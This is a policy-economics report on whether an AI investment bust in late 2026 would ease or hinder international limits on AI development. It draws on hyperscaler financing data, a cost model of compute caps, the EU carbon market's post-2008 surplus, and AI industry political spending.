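# Whether an AI investment bust would make international limits on AI easier or harder to agree

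## What an AI investment bust is and which international limits are at stake

An AI investment bust is a large, lasting fall in the money going into AI companies, chips and data centres. Even a steep fall in share prices does not count if it soon reverses. International limits on AI are binding agreements between states to restrict its development, for example by capping the computing power (compute) used to train a model. No such agreement was in force in early December 2026. By then AI-related shares had been falling, with interruptions, for two months, and the companies building AI data centres had come to depend heavily on borrowed money.

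Some people expect a bust to make limits easier to agree because it would weaken the AI industry's influence. AI companies have money to spend on politics, and their success helps sustain economic growth, construction jobs and many people's retirement savings. A bust would reduce each of these. Agreeing to stop building data centres could also cost a government less after a bust. During a boom it would give up hundreds of billions of dollars of planned investment, but after a bust investors would already have abandoned those projects. Negotiators might also have more time, since less money would probably slow AI scaling.

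Those who expect the opposite argue that chips and finished data centres would still be there after their owners went bankrupt, and that whoever bought them cheaply would want to run them. Governments may rescue the companies, and would then have their own reasons to want the industry to grow again. Leaders of a country in recession want growth from any source, and they may fear that a pause would let a rival take the lead. The public may also decide that AI was hype and stop listening to warnings about it.

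Each view combines several causal claims, and some can be true while others are false. A lot depends on who lent the money and who would lose it.

### Where the money comes from

The biggest spenders are the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, finds that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together made more than $210 billion of capital spending (spending on long-lived things such as buildings and chips) in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four expected to spend $720–740 billion for the year. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, gets $828 billion by including SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, and using the top of each company's expected range. For comparison, the United States spends roughly $1 trillion a year on defence.

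Until recently these companies could pay for their data centres with the earnings from their other businesses. The usual measure of this is free cash flow, the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capital spending. Fitzgerald's four companies had a combined free cash flow of $209 billion in the twelve months to September 2025, but only $62 billion in the following twelve months. In the third quarter of 2026, all of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's count except Microsoft had negative free cash flow.

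Companies are borrowing to fill the gap. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), written in January for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, forecast that investment on the planned scale would force companies to shift from cash flow to debt, with private credit (loans from investment funds rather than banks) playing a fast-growing part. Morgan Stanley has since projected nearly $570 billion of AI-related debt issues worldwide for 2026, more than double the previous year's figure, according to *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* (Minevich, 2026). On 6 November, Lagarde (2026), the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), told two members of the European Parliament that the hyperscalers' heavy bond sales had raised those companies' borrowing costs in both dollars and euros.

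Bonds appear on a company's balance sheet, but large technology companies have even larger commitments that do not. *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability*, a box by Puga and five colleagues (2026) that the ECB published in November, examines these commitments. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, the box's main figure is more than $4 trillion for eight companies in the second quarter of 2026, well above the liabilities on their balance sheets. A day earlier, the Federal Reserve had published a total of more than $3 trillion for seven companies. The two institutions covered different companies and used different methods, so the gap between the totals means little.

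A hyperscaler agrees to lease a data centre that another company will build and own. The owner then borrows against the promised payments from banks, bond investors or private credit funds. The hyperscaler owes payments much as if it had taken out the loan itself, but under US accounting rules the lease goes on its balance sheet only once the building is in use. Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana is financed this way. The investment firm Blue Owl Capital took 80% of the joint venture behind it, which kept the full debt off Meta's books. If earnings disappoint, the ECB expects such debts to appear gradually on balance sheets and the companies' credit ratings to worsen.

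Neoclouds are in a weaker position. These are smaller, usually indebted companies that buy AI chips and rent them out, and they have no search engine or shopping business to fall back on. In October the yield on 2031 bonds issued by CoreWeave, a neocloud, passed 16%, a level investors associate with distress. Minevich cites a Reuters figure of nearly 63% for the chance that CoreWeave defaults within five years. Lenders saw this risk even though Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had already agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity through 2032.

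That agreement resembles the industry's many circular deals, in which a supplier pays for part of the demand for its own product. A chipmaker invests in an AI developer, which spends the money on chips. A cloud company invests in a developer that promises to rent computing from it, and a lender then finances a data centre on the basis of that promise. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease payments on an Ohio campus for OpenAI, its customer. Minevich accepts that such deals can produce real growth. But outsiders cannot easily tell how much demand would remain if the suppliers stopped paying for it, as the ECB's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, complains in the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026). Since the valuations of supplier and customer depend on the same revenue, a default by one also quickly hurts the other.

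Long contracts also make investment slow to respond to bad news, because a company that loses half its market value still owes the money it has committed. According to Fitzgerald, Google ended September with $924 billion of future purchase commitments. Meta's lease payments in Louisiana do not begin until 2029.

### The sell-off of October to December 2026

The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and Nvidia's shares both reached records on 6 October. On 30 October, after the hyperscalers had reported their spending, the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 2.9%, its worst day since June. On 5 November it fell another 5.5%. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that Nvidia fell 9.3% that day and its rival AMD fell 17.3%, and connects the selling to that week's midterm elections, in which voters backed limits on data centres.

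Prices then recovered a little before the worst week, which began on 16 November. The Nasdaq Composite lost 10.02% that week and the S&P 500 lost 8.61%, according to 财联社's *美股收盘* (2026). The Nasdaq-100, which holds the largest companies on the exchange, ended the week 20% below its peak, the usual threshold for a bear market. About half of the Composite's loss came on Friday 20 November. Nvidia fell 14% that day after reports that US regulators were examining its accounting, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026).

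Investors gave several reasons. *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* (Troise and Veiga, 2026) mentions doubts about whether AI companies' valuations and spending were justified, and the election of candidates who want slower data-centre construction. Interest rates were high and expected to rise further. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also resigned in November amid a personal scandal. Nvidia's shares jumped 30% in a day when the board reinstated him on 23 November, but Nvidia, the large cloud companies and most chipmakers were falling again two days later (Deutscher, 2026, *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*).

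By 3 December the Nasdaq Composite had risen 9.5% from its 20 November close. The next day it fell 2.4% to 24,187, almost exactly where it had closed after the fall of 5 November. The trigger this time seems to have been news about revenue as well as about Nvidia. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20% below the company's fourth-quarter target.

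| Date (2026) | Nasdaq Composite at close | Distance below October record |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November | 24,315 | 12% |
| 13 November | about 25,140 | 9% |
| 20 November | 22,618 | 18% |
| 3 December | 24,773 | 10% |
| 4 December | 24,187 | 12% |

(The closes for 13 November and 3 December follow from the percentage and point changes that the news agencies published. Stanciuc's figures imply a record of about 27,600.)

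### Whether companies have cut their plans

These are falls in market value, but a bust requires a fall in investment, and the hyperscalers show little sign of one. Between July and October, the four companies in Fitzgerald's count lowered the top of their combined spending forecast for 2026 from $745 billion to $740 billion. The reduction came from Microsoft, which blamed other firms for delivering capacity late. The companies promised more spending for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the combined total is likely to reach a trillion dollars.

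Those promises date from late October, before the worst of the selling, so they are weaker evidence than they look. Still, company reports from November point the same way. Nvidia's quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, more than double that of a year earlier. Micron, which makes memory chips, had already sold 75% of its production capacity for 2027. In *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*, Thoelcke (2026) described analysts trimming their forecasts on 12 November while companies that rent out chips spoke of customers lined up for years.

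Funding for AI companies looks shakier than spending on data centres. Minevich puts worldwide AI funding at $239.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $153.1 billion in the second and $103.3 billion in the third. This 57% fall in half a year would count as a bust if it lasted. But a few enormous deals can dominate a quarter, so three quarters of data are not enough to separate a trend from the timing of such deals. In November, for example, the AI developer Anthropic raised more than $93 billion by listing its shares, nearly as much as the third-quarter total.

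The clearest warning is about neoclouds. *新型態雲端資本支出預測大砍近四成 AI資料中心擴建腳步放緩* (何, 2026) reported on 8 December that analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence had cut their forecast of neocloud capital spending up to 2030 by almost 40%, from $1.27 trillion to $754.8 billion. The analysts blamed difficulties with construction, permits and finance, including high interest rates and weaker credit markets. They also cut their forecasts for data-centre spending by 11% for Microsoft and 2% for Amazon. These are outside estimates rather than company plans, and they still show combined spending by neoclouds and hyperscalers growing by about 40% in 2027 and 7–9% in 2028.

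By early December 2026 the industry had lost a large amount of market value. The neoclouds may have been entering a bust, but the hyperscalers, which do most of the spending, had not entered one.

### Two distinctions between busts

In a sectoral bust, losses fall mainly on the AI industry and its investors, while in an economy-wide crash they spread through lenders and household wealth into a general recession. An AI bust could spread through lenders because banks, bondholders and private credit funds have lent money against the hyperscalers' promises. It could also reach households, because millions of Americans hold savings in the S&P 500, and a handful of technology companies make up an outsized share of the index. AI investment has also been a substantial part of economic growth, so growth would slow if companies merely stopped building.

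It is hard to say how likely the losses are to spread. In January Aldasoro and colleagues judged the risks to financial stability moderate. In November the ECB thought that euro-area banks had no material direct exposure to a fall in AI-related assets, but that they could suffer through their strong links with investment funds and other non-banks. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, is more worried, and expects a downturn among the technology giants to spread through the whole economy. The data up to early December fit a fall confined to the technology sector somewhat better. On 4 December most shares outside technology held up, and US unemployment had edged down to 4%. Figures released the same day also showed that employers shed 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 85,000, though a single month's figure could mean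 very little.

Busts also differ in their cause. In a financing bust, higher borrowing costs or excessive debt stop the investment while the technology keeps improving. In a capability bust, investors leave because the technology has fallen short of what they expected. The telecom boom of the late 1990s ended in something close to a pure financing bust. Companies borrowed to lay fibre-optic cable ahead of demand and many went bankrupt, but demand eventually caught up and the networks were used. In an AI capability bust, models would stop improving much or would turn out not to do enough useful work, and cheaper loans would not bring investors back. A capability bust should also change beliefs about AI more than a financing bust would, because a data-centre company's failure to refinance its bonds is no reason to stop expecting very powerful AI soon.

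Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, reads the week of 16 November as showing a problem with how companies finance AI, not with AI itself. The evidence for this reading is decent. The yield on ten-year US government bonds, which sets a floor under what companies pay to borrow, was about 5%. Investors were nearly certain that the Federal Reserve would raise its interest rate again on 8–9 December. The ECB found that the hyperscalers' earnings had broadly kept pace with expectations. OpenAI's flat revenue fits this reading less well. It came after a muted response to GPT-6.2, the company's newest model, and an outsider cannot tell from a revenue figure whether customers found the technology disappointing, preferred a competitor's product or had bought as much as they needed for now.

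Some investors sold because they expected voters and politicians to restrict data centres, a third cause that fits neither type. This makes the evidence from 2026 harder to use. If investors sell because they expect limits, and limits then come, the political change caused the fall in prices, and the fall may have contributed nothing to that change.

### Policy windows

Those who say a bust would open the way to limits expect it to create a policy window, a short period in which governments can adopt a proposal that was politically impossible before. The term comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who studied why governments suddenly act on ideas that have been around for years. His *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) drew on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s.

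The answer has three parts, which Kingdon calls streams because each develops mostly independently. The first is problems, the conditions that officials believe they should do something about. A disaster or a striking statistic can turn a familiar condition into a problem. The second is proposals, which specialists draft and revise among themselves, often long before anyone in power wants them. The third is politics, which includes the national mood, election results and pressure from organised interests. A policy window opens when the problems or the politics change. Someone then has to quickly present a ready proposal as a solution to the problem that has everyone's attention, because the window closes when the crisis fades from view, key people leave office or officials feel they have already done something.

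A bust would affect the politics of limiting AI by weakening a powerful interest group. But it would also leave governments facing lost savings and unpaid loans, and stricter lending rules or a rescue are more obvious responses to those problems than a cap on AI training. Advocates of limits would need to persuade officials that the crash and the dangers of AI are connected, or another event, such as a serious accident with an AI system, would have to draw attention to those dangers at about the same time.

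Kingdon was also describing one country's government. An international limit needs a policy window to open in several countries at once, including at least the United States and China, whose governments would be bargaining under quite different economic conditions.

### The kinds of limit

Proposals for limits differ in what they restrict. A cap on training compute limits how many arithmetic operations a developer may use to train one model. Companies could still run and sell the models they already have. Inspectors would check compliance by tracking AI chips and what their owners use them for. The main weakness is that researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute, so a strict cap becomes loose unless states keep lowering it.

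A cap on new data centres is cruder but easier to check, since a large building with its own power supply is hard to hide. It restricts ordinary uses of AI along with dangerous ones, because the same chips can answer customers' questions or train a more powerful model. It also does not affect existing data centres. Local and national caps have political support in the United States, as the midterm results showed, but they do not bind anyone abroad.

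A halt to superintelligence development is aimed directly at what worries its supporters, the creation of AI that far exceeds human abilities in all areas. But nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce such a system, so in practice a halt has to rely on more measurable rules, usually a compute cap and restrictions on some kinds of research.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a detailed draft treaty published in November 2025, combines these elements. Aaron Scher and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI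 released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the ban would rule out even new models trained with that much computation.

The draft also requires owners to move any cluster more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips into registered sites where inspectors can monitor it. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so sixteen running nonstop at full speed would need about two years to reach 10²⁴. The limit is this low so that anyone who wanted to break the ban faster would need more chips and would have to hide them. States would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, while current applications of AI could continue. Scher and colleagues believed the agreement would be enough to prevent superintelligence if states put it into effect straight away, but acknowledged that the political will to do so did not yet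 exist.

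## How a fall in investment changes the cost of a limit

A cap costs a company the profit it would have made by exceeding the cap, so a company that never meant to exceed it loses nothing. Economists say that a cap binds when it makes someone do less than they otherwise would. The claim that a bust makes limits cheaper therefore means that a bust stops some caps from binding.

This argument seems right for limits on building data centres, but it is much weaker for limits on what owners may do with chips they already have.

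### The cost of a cap before and after a bust

Suppose the AI industry earns aK − K²/2 from K units of compute. The letter a stands for demand. The first unit earns nearly a, and each further unit earns one less than the unit before it, because customers with the most valuable uses come first. If each unit costs c, the industry's profit is

aK − K²/2 − cK.

The industry adds units until the next one would earn only what it costs, at K = a − c. A cap below that amount removes the profit on every unit between the cap and a − c. That profit falls steadily from the first of these units to almost zero on the last, so the total loss is the area of a triangle, equal to half the square of the gap between the cap and a − c.

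Suppose, for illustration, that each unit sells for 10 minus half the number of units built. A unit costs 4, of which 3 is capital (buying and installing the chips) and 1 is running costs. The industry maximizes its profit by building 6 units, which earns it 18. A cap of 3 units would have reduced that profit to 13.5, so the cap would have cost the industry 4.5.

Now suppose that the industry has built its 6 units and demand falls to 7. A company starting from nothing would want only 3 units at that level of demand, so a cap of 3 on new building would cost nothing. A complete ban on construction would also cost nothing, because a seventh unit would cost 4 and earn less than 1, so nobody wants to build one.

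Limits on use are different because owners cannot recover the 3 they have already spent on each existing unit. They will keep a unit running as long as it earns enough to cover its running cost of 1. Even the sixth unit does, so all 6 stay in use. An order to switch off 3 of them would cost the owners 4.5, the same as the cap would have cost before anyone built anything.

The bust makes a limit on use less costly in one sense. If a government had ordered owners to switch off 3 units at the height of the boom, just after they had paid for them, the owners would have lost 13.5, which is the 4.5 from before plus the 9 they had spent on the 3 idle units. The fall in demand reduces this loss to 4.5. Demand would have to fall to 4 for the loss to be zero.

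The cost of a limit also depends on what caused the bust. In a capability bust, customers want less compute, so a falls. In a financing bust, customers may want as much as ever, but borrowing becomes more expensive, so c rises. Suppose demand stays at 10 but the capital cost of a unit doubles from 3 to 6. Companies starting from nothing would again build only 3 units, so a cap of 3 on building would again cost nothing. But the existing chips are as valuable as they were in the boom, so switching off 3 of them still costs 13.5.

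| Situation | Cost of holding building to 3 units | Cost of holding use to 3 of 6 existing units |
|---|---|---|
| Boom: demand 10, capital cost 3 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Demand falls to 7 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Capital cost rises to 6 | 0 | 13.5 |

(Running cost is 1 throughout. The building column shows the loss to an industry starting from nothing.)

If the trouble of late 2026 was mainly financial, as much of the evidence suggests, it did little to lower the cost of limits on AI use.

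Existing proposals include limits on building and limits on use. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute*, a blog post, targets the factories that make the most advanced chips, above all those of the Taiwanese company TSMC. For AI companies this is a limit on building, so a bust would make it cheaper. For TSMC, which has already paid for its factories, it is a limit on use. The website Keep the Future Human proposes global limits on the compute used to train and run models. It describes chips that would do a set amount of work and then need fresh permission to continue, which is a limit on use. A cap on the size of training runs is also a limit on use, but it should cost owners less than switching their chips off, since they could still run existing models on them.

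So a bust lowers the cost most for limits that leave existing compute alone. A ban on construction after the bust would keep the industry at 6 units, and how much the ban slowed AI would depend on how the owners used them.

In December 2026 even limits on building would have been costly, because the hyperscalers still planned to spend more in 2027 than in 2026. A cap on neoclouds might have cost much less, because Bloomberg Intelligence had sharply cut its forecast of their spending. If the new forecast is right, a cap above it would cost them nothing. Contracts complicate this, because a company that has paid for half a data centre may want to finish it even when demand is too low to justify starting one.

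### What the sums leave out

The model includes only profit, but a government may also want compute for military or diplomatic reasons. If it values each unit at 3 more than customers do, demand of 7 is worth 10 to that government. After the fall in demand, the limit on building would then cost 4.5 and the limit on use 13.5, the same as in the boom. A bust could therefore reduce the cost of limits to investors without changing a defence ministry's view of them.

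Companies may also hope for a recovery. A cap of 3 on building costs nothing while demand is 7. But if there is an even chance that demand will return to 10 by the time the old chips wear out, a cap still in force then has an expected cost of 2.25 in that later period. Companies that plan that far ahead would therefore oppose a permanent cap during a bust, though probably less strongly than during a boom.

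The biggest omission is the harm that AI might do to people outside the industry, which is the reason for wanting limits. A cap that forbids only what nobody plans to do costs nothing and prevents nothing. Its benefit comes later, if demand recovers while the cap is still in force. So it matters a lot whether caps that stop binding in a slump bind again afterwards, and how long that takes.

### The EU carbon market after 2008

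The European Union has run something close to this experiment. Since 2005, its Emissions Trading System has capped the carbon emissions of power plants and factories. Governments issue a limited number of permits, and a company must hand one in for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. Companies can sell permits they do not need or save them for later years. The price of a permit is what companies will pay to emit one more tonne, so it tracks how tightly the cap binds. In the model, this price corresponds to the gap between the cap and what companies would like to do, which is 3 in the boom and 0 after demand falls.

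Officials expected the emissions cap for 2008–2012 to be demanding, and in 2008 companies emitted slightly more than that year's permits covered. Then the financial crisis cut industrial production and electricity demand, and emissions under the cap fell by 11.6% in 2009. The annual figures come from the European Commission's *The state of the European carbon market in 2012* (2012).

| Year | Permits and credits supplied | Emissions | Surplus that year | Running total |
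|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2,076 | 2,100 | −24 | −24 |
| 2009 | 2,105 | 1,860 | 244 | 220 |
| 2010 | 2,204 | 1,919 | 285 | 505 |
| 2011 | 2,336 | 1,886 | 450 | 955 |

(Millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide or the equivalent.)

The price collapsed, as the model would predict. According to Gerlagh, Heijmans and Rosendahl (2020), in *COVID-19 Tests the Market Stability Reserve*, a permit cost €25 at the end of August 2008 and less than €10 the following February. The price recovered to around €13 for a year or so, then fell again and stayed below €10 from 2012 to 2017. It never reached zero, although companies had more permits than they needed every year from 2009. *The economics of the EU ETS market stability reserve* attributes the remaining value entirely to expectations about the future. Companies could save permits, so one they did not need in 2012 still had some value if they might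 need it in 2025. The simple model leaves out this hope of recovery, which was worth several euros a tonne.

Researchers disagree about how much of this the recession caused. The Commission called the crisis "clearly the major cause" of the fall in emissions, but I4CE's *Assessing the factors behind CO2 emissions changes* estimates that emissions fell short of business as usual by roughly 1.1 billion tonnes, of which the downturn accounted for about 300 million and the growth of renewable energy for about 500 million. Companies could also meet part of their obligations with cheap credits from projects outside the EU. They had used 549 million by the end of 2011, and without them the surplus would have been 406 million instead of 955 million.

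Koch, Fuss and colleagues go further in *Causes of the EU ETS price drop*, rejecting the common view that falling demand was the main cause of the low price. They compared monthly permit prices from January 2008 to October 2013 with fuel prices, economic activity, renewable electricity and the supply of foreign credits. Economic activity mattered most, but about 90% of the variation in price changes remained unexplained. This is a good reason not to treat the price as a pure measure of the recession, but we can infer less from it about the surplus. Companies can keep permits for years, so the price depends partly on what they think politicians will do, and political news would not appear in data on output or wind power. The timing also suggests that the recession caused most of the first fall in price, which came before the large inflow of credits, and a smaller share of the second, which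 began in 2011.

### A cheaper target that the EU did not adopt

The crisis also made it cheaper for the EU to tighten its emissions limits. In 2008 the EU had committed to cutting emissions to 20% below their 1990 level by 2020, and had offered to go to 30% if other countries made comparable efforts. The European Commission's *Analysis of options to move beyond 20% greenhouse gas emission reductions* (2010) estimated that the recession had reduced the cost of the 20% target in 2020 from at least €70 billion to €48 billion. It put the cost of the 30% target at €81 billion, only €11 billion more than the EU had expected to pay for 20%.

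The Commission still did not propose moving to 30%. Other countries had not met the EU's conditions, since the Copenhagen climate summit of 2009 had ended without a binding agreement. It also pointed out that companies had lower profits and less access to bank loans, so they were less able to pay even the reduced cost. Bellona (2010), an environmental organisation, blamed opposition from Germany, Poland and Italy in particular.

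This is the most direct evidence against the idea that governments adopt limits when limits become cheap, but applying it to AI without adjustment would be a mistake.

Cutting emissions means spending money on new equipment, which is hard when credit is scarce. A cap on compute would require companies to hold back spending, so scarce credit would make the cap easier to accept. The EU was also in an economy-wide crash, whereas after a bust confined to the AI sector, the rest of the economy would be in better shape to bear the cost of a limit.

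### How long the cap took to bind again

The price of a permit was €25 in August 2008 and did not return to that level until September 2018. By this measure, the cap took about ten years to bind as tightly as it had before the crisis. It has tightened a great deal since, and in November 2026 the Chinese financial site 中财网 quoted a price of €88.9.

The surplus has lasted even longer. edie's *EU ETS emissions fall 2% but surplus allowances approach 2 billion* reported that it doubled in 2012, to about a year's worth of emissions. At the end of 2025 it was still 1.02 billion permits, according to the European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026). Sandbag's *EU ETS review impacts on the market balance* (2026), which also counts permits in official reserves, puts it at 1.9 billion, or 1.7 times 2025 emissions. The price can be high despite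 the surplus because the cap shrinks every year and companies expect permits to become scarce.

Economic growth did not remove the surplus of permits by itself. In its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment* (2014), the European Commission projected that if the rules stayed the same, the surplus would pass 2.6 billion by 2020 and still be around 2.1 billion in 2028. Changing the rules was slow. The Commission first proposed to postpone the sale of 900 million permits, which the European Parliament voted against in April 2013 before later accepting a version of it. In 2015 the EU created the Market Stability Reserve, which began work in 2019. When the surplus is above 833 million permits, the EU auctions fewer the next year and puts the difference in the reserve. Under a revision agreed in 2018, it also cancels permits when the reserve grows too large. By the end of 2024 it had cancelled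 3.2 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market reform seeks to end invalidation of surplus emissions permits*, which is more than the whole surplus the crisis left.

### Agreeing not to do what nobody wants to do

The EU had set its cap before the crisis. Governments negotiating AI limits after a bust would be setting theirs during the downturn, and could easily pick a level that required no change from them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argue that states do this routinely, and that most treaties require only small departures from what states would have done anyway. They think this is why states usually comply even when nobody threatens to punish them, which other scholars had taken as evidence that enforcement matters little.

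Their examples include the first US–Soviet agreement on strategic arms, in 1972. It froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles when the United States was building none, and let the Soviet Union finish those it had under construction. A second agreement, in 1979, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. They make a similar point about the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, since most of the cuts in emissions came before states ratified it. The protocol also supports a more hopeful view, because governments later tightened it until it required them to phase out most of these chemicals.

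Supporters of a cap can reply that a limit governments accept when it costs them nothing can restrain them later without any new negotiation. A cap of 3 on building costs nothing when demand is 7, but it costs 4.5 if demand returns to 10 and 18 if demand grows to 13. The EU's experience partly supports this, since its cap survived a decade of low prices and is now a tight constraint. But the EU first had to cancel billions of permits, which it could do by passing a law, whereas a treaty usually cannot change without the consent of the states it restrains.

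Negotiators could try to avoid this problem by writing the tightening into the agreement. The Market Stability Reserve works somewhat like this, and Gerlagh and colleagues tested it in a simulation of the pandemic. A three-year slump reduced demand by 585 million permits, the reserve cancelled 560 million, and the price hardly moved. When demand stayed low for decades, it fell by 2,859 million permits in total, but the reserve cancelled only 190 million. The reserve responds to the permits that companies save, and companies save fewer if they do not expect to need them later. An AI investment bust is lasting by definition, so a rule that lowered a compute cap only when unused capacity piled up might fail in the same way. A fixed schedule of reductions would avoid this, but it would be harder to agree because companies and governments could see in advance when it would start to constrain them.

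Enforcement would also have to be ready before the cap began to bind. Downs and colleagues illustrate why with two states that each start with tariffs of 100% and respond to cheating by suspending their agreement. The threat of a two-period suspension is enough to sustain a 5% cut in tariffs. Even the threat of a permanent suspension cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the gains from cheating grow faster than the gains from cooperating as the cuts deepen. Similarly, an unchanged compute cap would require deeper cuts as demand recovered, so penalties and inspections that were adequate during the bust could become far too weak a few years later.

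Companies would also have a reason to lobby against the cap again. In November 2026, with permits near €90, Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) described a leaked compromise that would protect European industry from rising carbon costs with concessions on free permits and international credits. In April, the Commission had already proposed to stop cancelling permits in the reserve.

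## Whether losses weaken the AI industry's political influence

Companies fight limits that would cost them money, but to do so they need resources and officials who will listen. Some campaigners expect a bust to deprive AI companies of both. Remmelt, who coordinates research on stopping or pausing AI at AI Safety Camp, a programme for people new to AI safety research, argued this in *An AI crash is our best bet for restricting AI*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2024. The post later became part of the series *Preparing for an AI Market Crash* (2025).

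The AI industry lost influence in 2026, but much of this happened before the worst falls in its share prices. There is also good evidence that industries often lobby harder after losing money.

### The case for a window

Remmelt (2025) argues in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* that a crash would dry up AI companies' funding and turn journalists against them, leaving executives with less time and credibility to resist new rules. Many groups already have complaints about AI, including artists, workers, environmentalists and people who study deepfakes. For a short time, they could win compute limits, bans on data scraping, worker protections and stricter liability for harmful products. Remmelt expects public anger about the wasted money to help them.

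One strength of this argument is that the groups don't need to agree about why AI is dangerous. Remmelt expects rules aimed at human-level AI to be harder to pass after a crash, since the public would doubt that such AI was coming. But an illustrator can support a compute cap without any view on whether human-level AI is coming. Even a modest chance of a crash is enough to justify preparing for one, if preparing takes few resources and a crash would create a large opportunity to pass limits.

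But the coalition could break up once its members started getting what they wanted. Illustrators might settle for payment and workers for job protections, and a national parliament can grant both. Of the demands on the list, only compute limits look much like the international limits this report considers, and they are probably not most of these groups' first priority.

Remmelt's later doubts were mainly about whether the crash would come. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, Remmelt thought a crash less likely because the incoming administration had close ties to technology investors. Remmelt had also bet on a crash, on terms that depended partly on AI companies' revenue. Remmelt cut the estimated chance of winning to a quarter and then to an eighth because it had become hard to imagine so many paying customers leaving. Remmelt still thought a crash fairly likely, but expected that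 most customers might keep their subscriptions even if investment slumped. This matters for the industry's political influence because companies could use the subscription revenue to keep paying lobbyists.

### What the industry's money bought in 2026

Campaign money is the easiest link between profits and influence to measure. In the United States, committees called super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The four biggest hyperscalers together make more than that in capital investments every hour.

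Only an extraordinarily deep bust would leave the AI industry unable to afford its political spending. Its largest political network, Leading the Future, also relies on a few very rich people. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its main donors. They would be poorer after a bust, but could probably still afford donations of this size. A bust could, however, change whether they think the money is well spent.

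They already had reasons to doubt it. The network wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described the aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. The network's most prominent target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and then ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

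After that, the industry's committees mostly kept away from close races. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers Sledge interviewed thought the committees had realized how unpopular AI had become. In the biggest exception, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already concluded in October that AI money in politics was not working.

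Losses cannot explain much of this, because AI companies' share prices were at or near record highs for most of the campaign. Voters' hostility to AI seems a better explanation.

AI companies also fund supporters of regulation. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, has significant backing from Anthropic. It spent about $15 million supporting Bores, nearly twice what Leading the Future spent opposing him. A bust that hurt Anthropic could deprive supporters of regulation of one of their richest backers. The industry's opponents could gain or lose overall, depending on which AI companies lost the most.

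### Jobs, savings and access to officials

The industry can also argue that data centres bring jobs and local tax revenue. A bust would make promises of new jobs less believable, but they did not persuade voters even during the boom. Voters chose some form of restriction or ban in all but one of the 41 local measures on data centres in the November elections (Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Towns that put data centres on the ballot were probably more hostile than average, but a poll in October found that 71% of people in Ohio favoured a temporary ban on new construction. Ohio already had more than 200 working data centres, so unfamiliarity does not explain the opposition.

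Existing jobs are harder for politicians to ignore than promised ones. The economist Anne Krueger has suggested that people care more about the welfare of individuals they can identify than about that of unknown beneficiaries. Nobody yet knows who would work at a planned data centre, but people can identify the technicians at an existing one and the school district that depends on its taxes. After a bust, a town that would happily refuse a new data centre might fight an international agreement that closed the one it had.

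Many voters also own shares in technology companies through their pensions. Tyson Slocum of the campaign group Public Citizen writes in Branch and Beller's *Expert Predictions on What's at Stake in AI Policy in 2026* (2026) that the seven largest technology companies made up a third of the S&P 500 at the start of 2026. These savers lose money when investors expect limits on AI. CBS News reported in *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* that the Nasdaq Composite fell 147 points, roughly half a percent, in one day in September after AI executives called for slower development.

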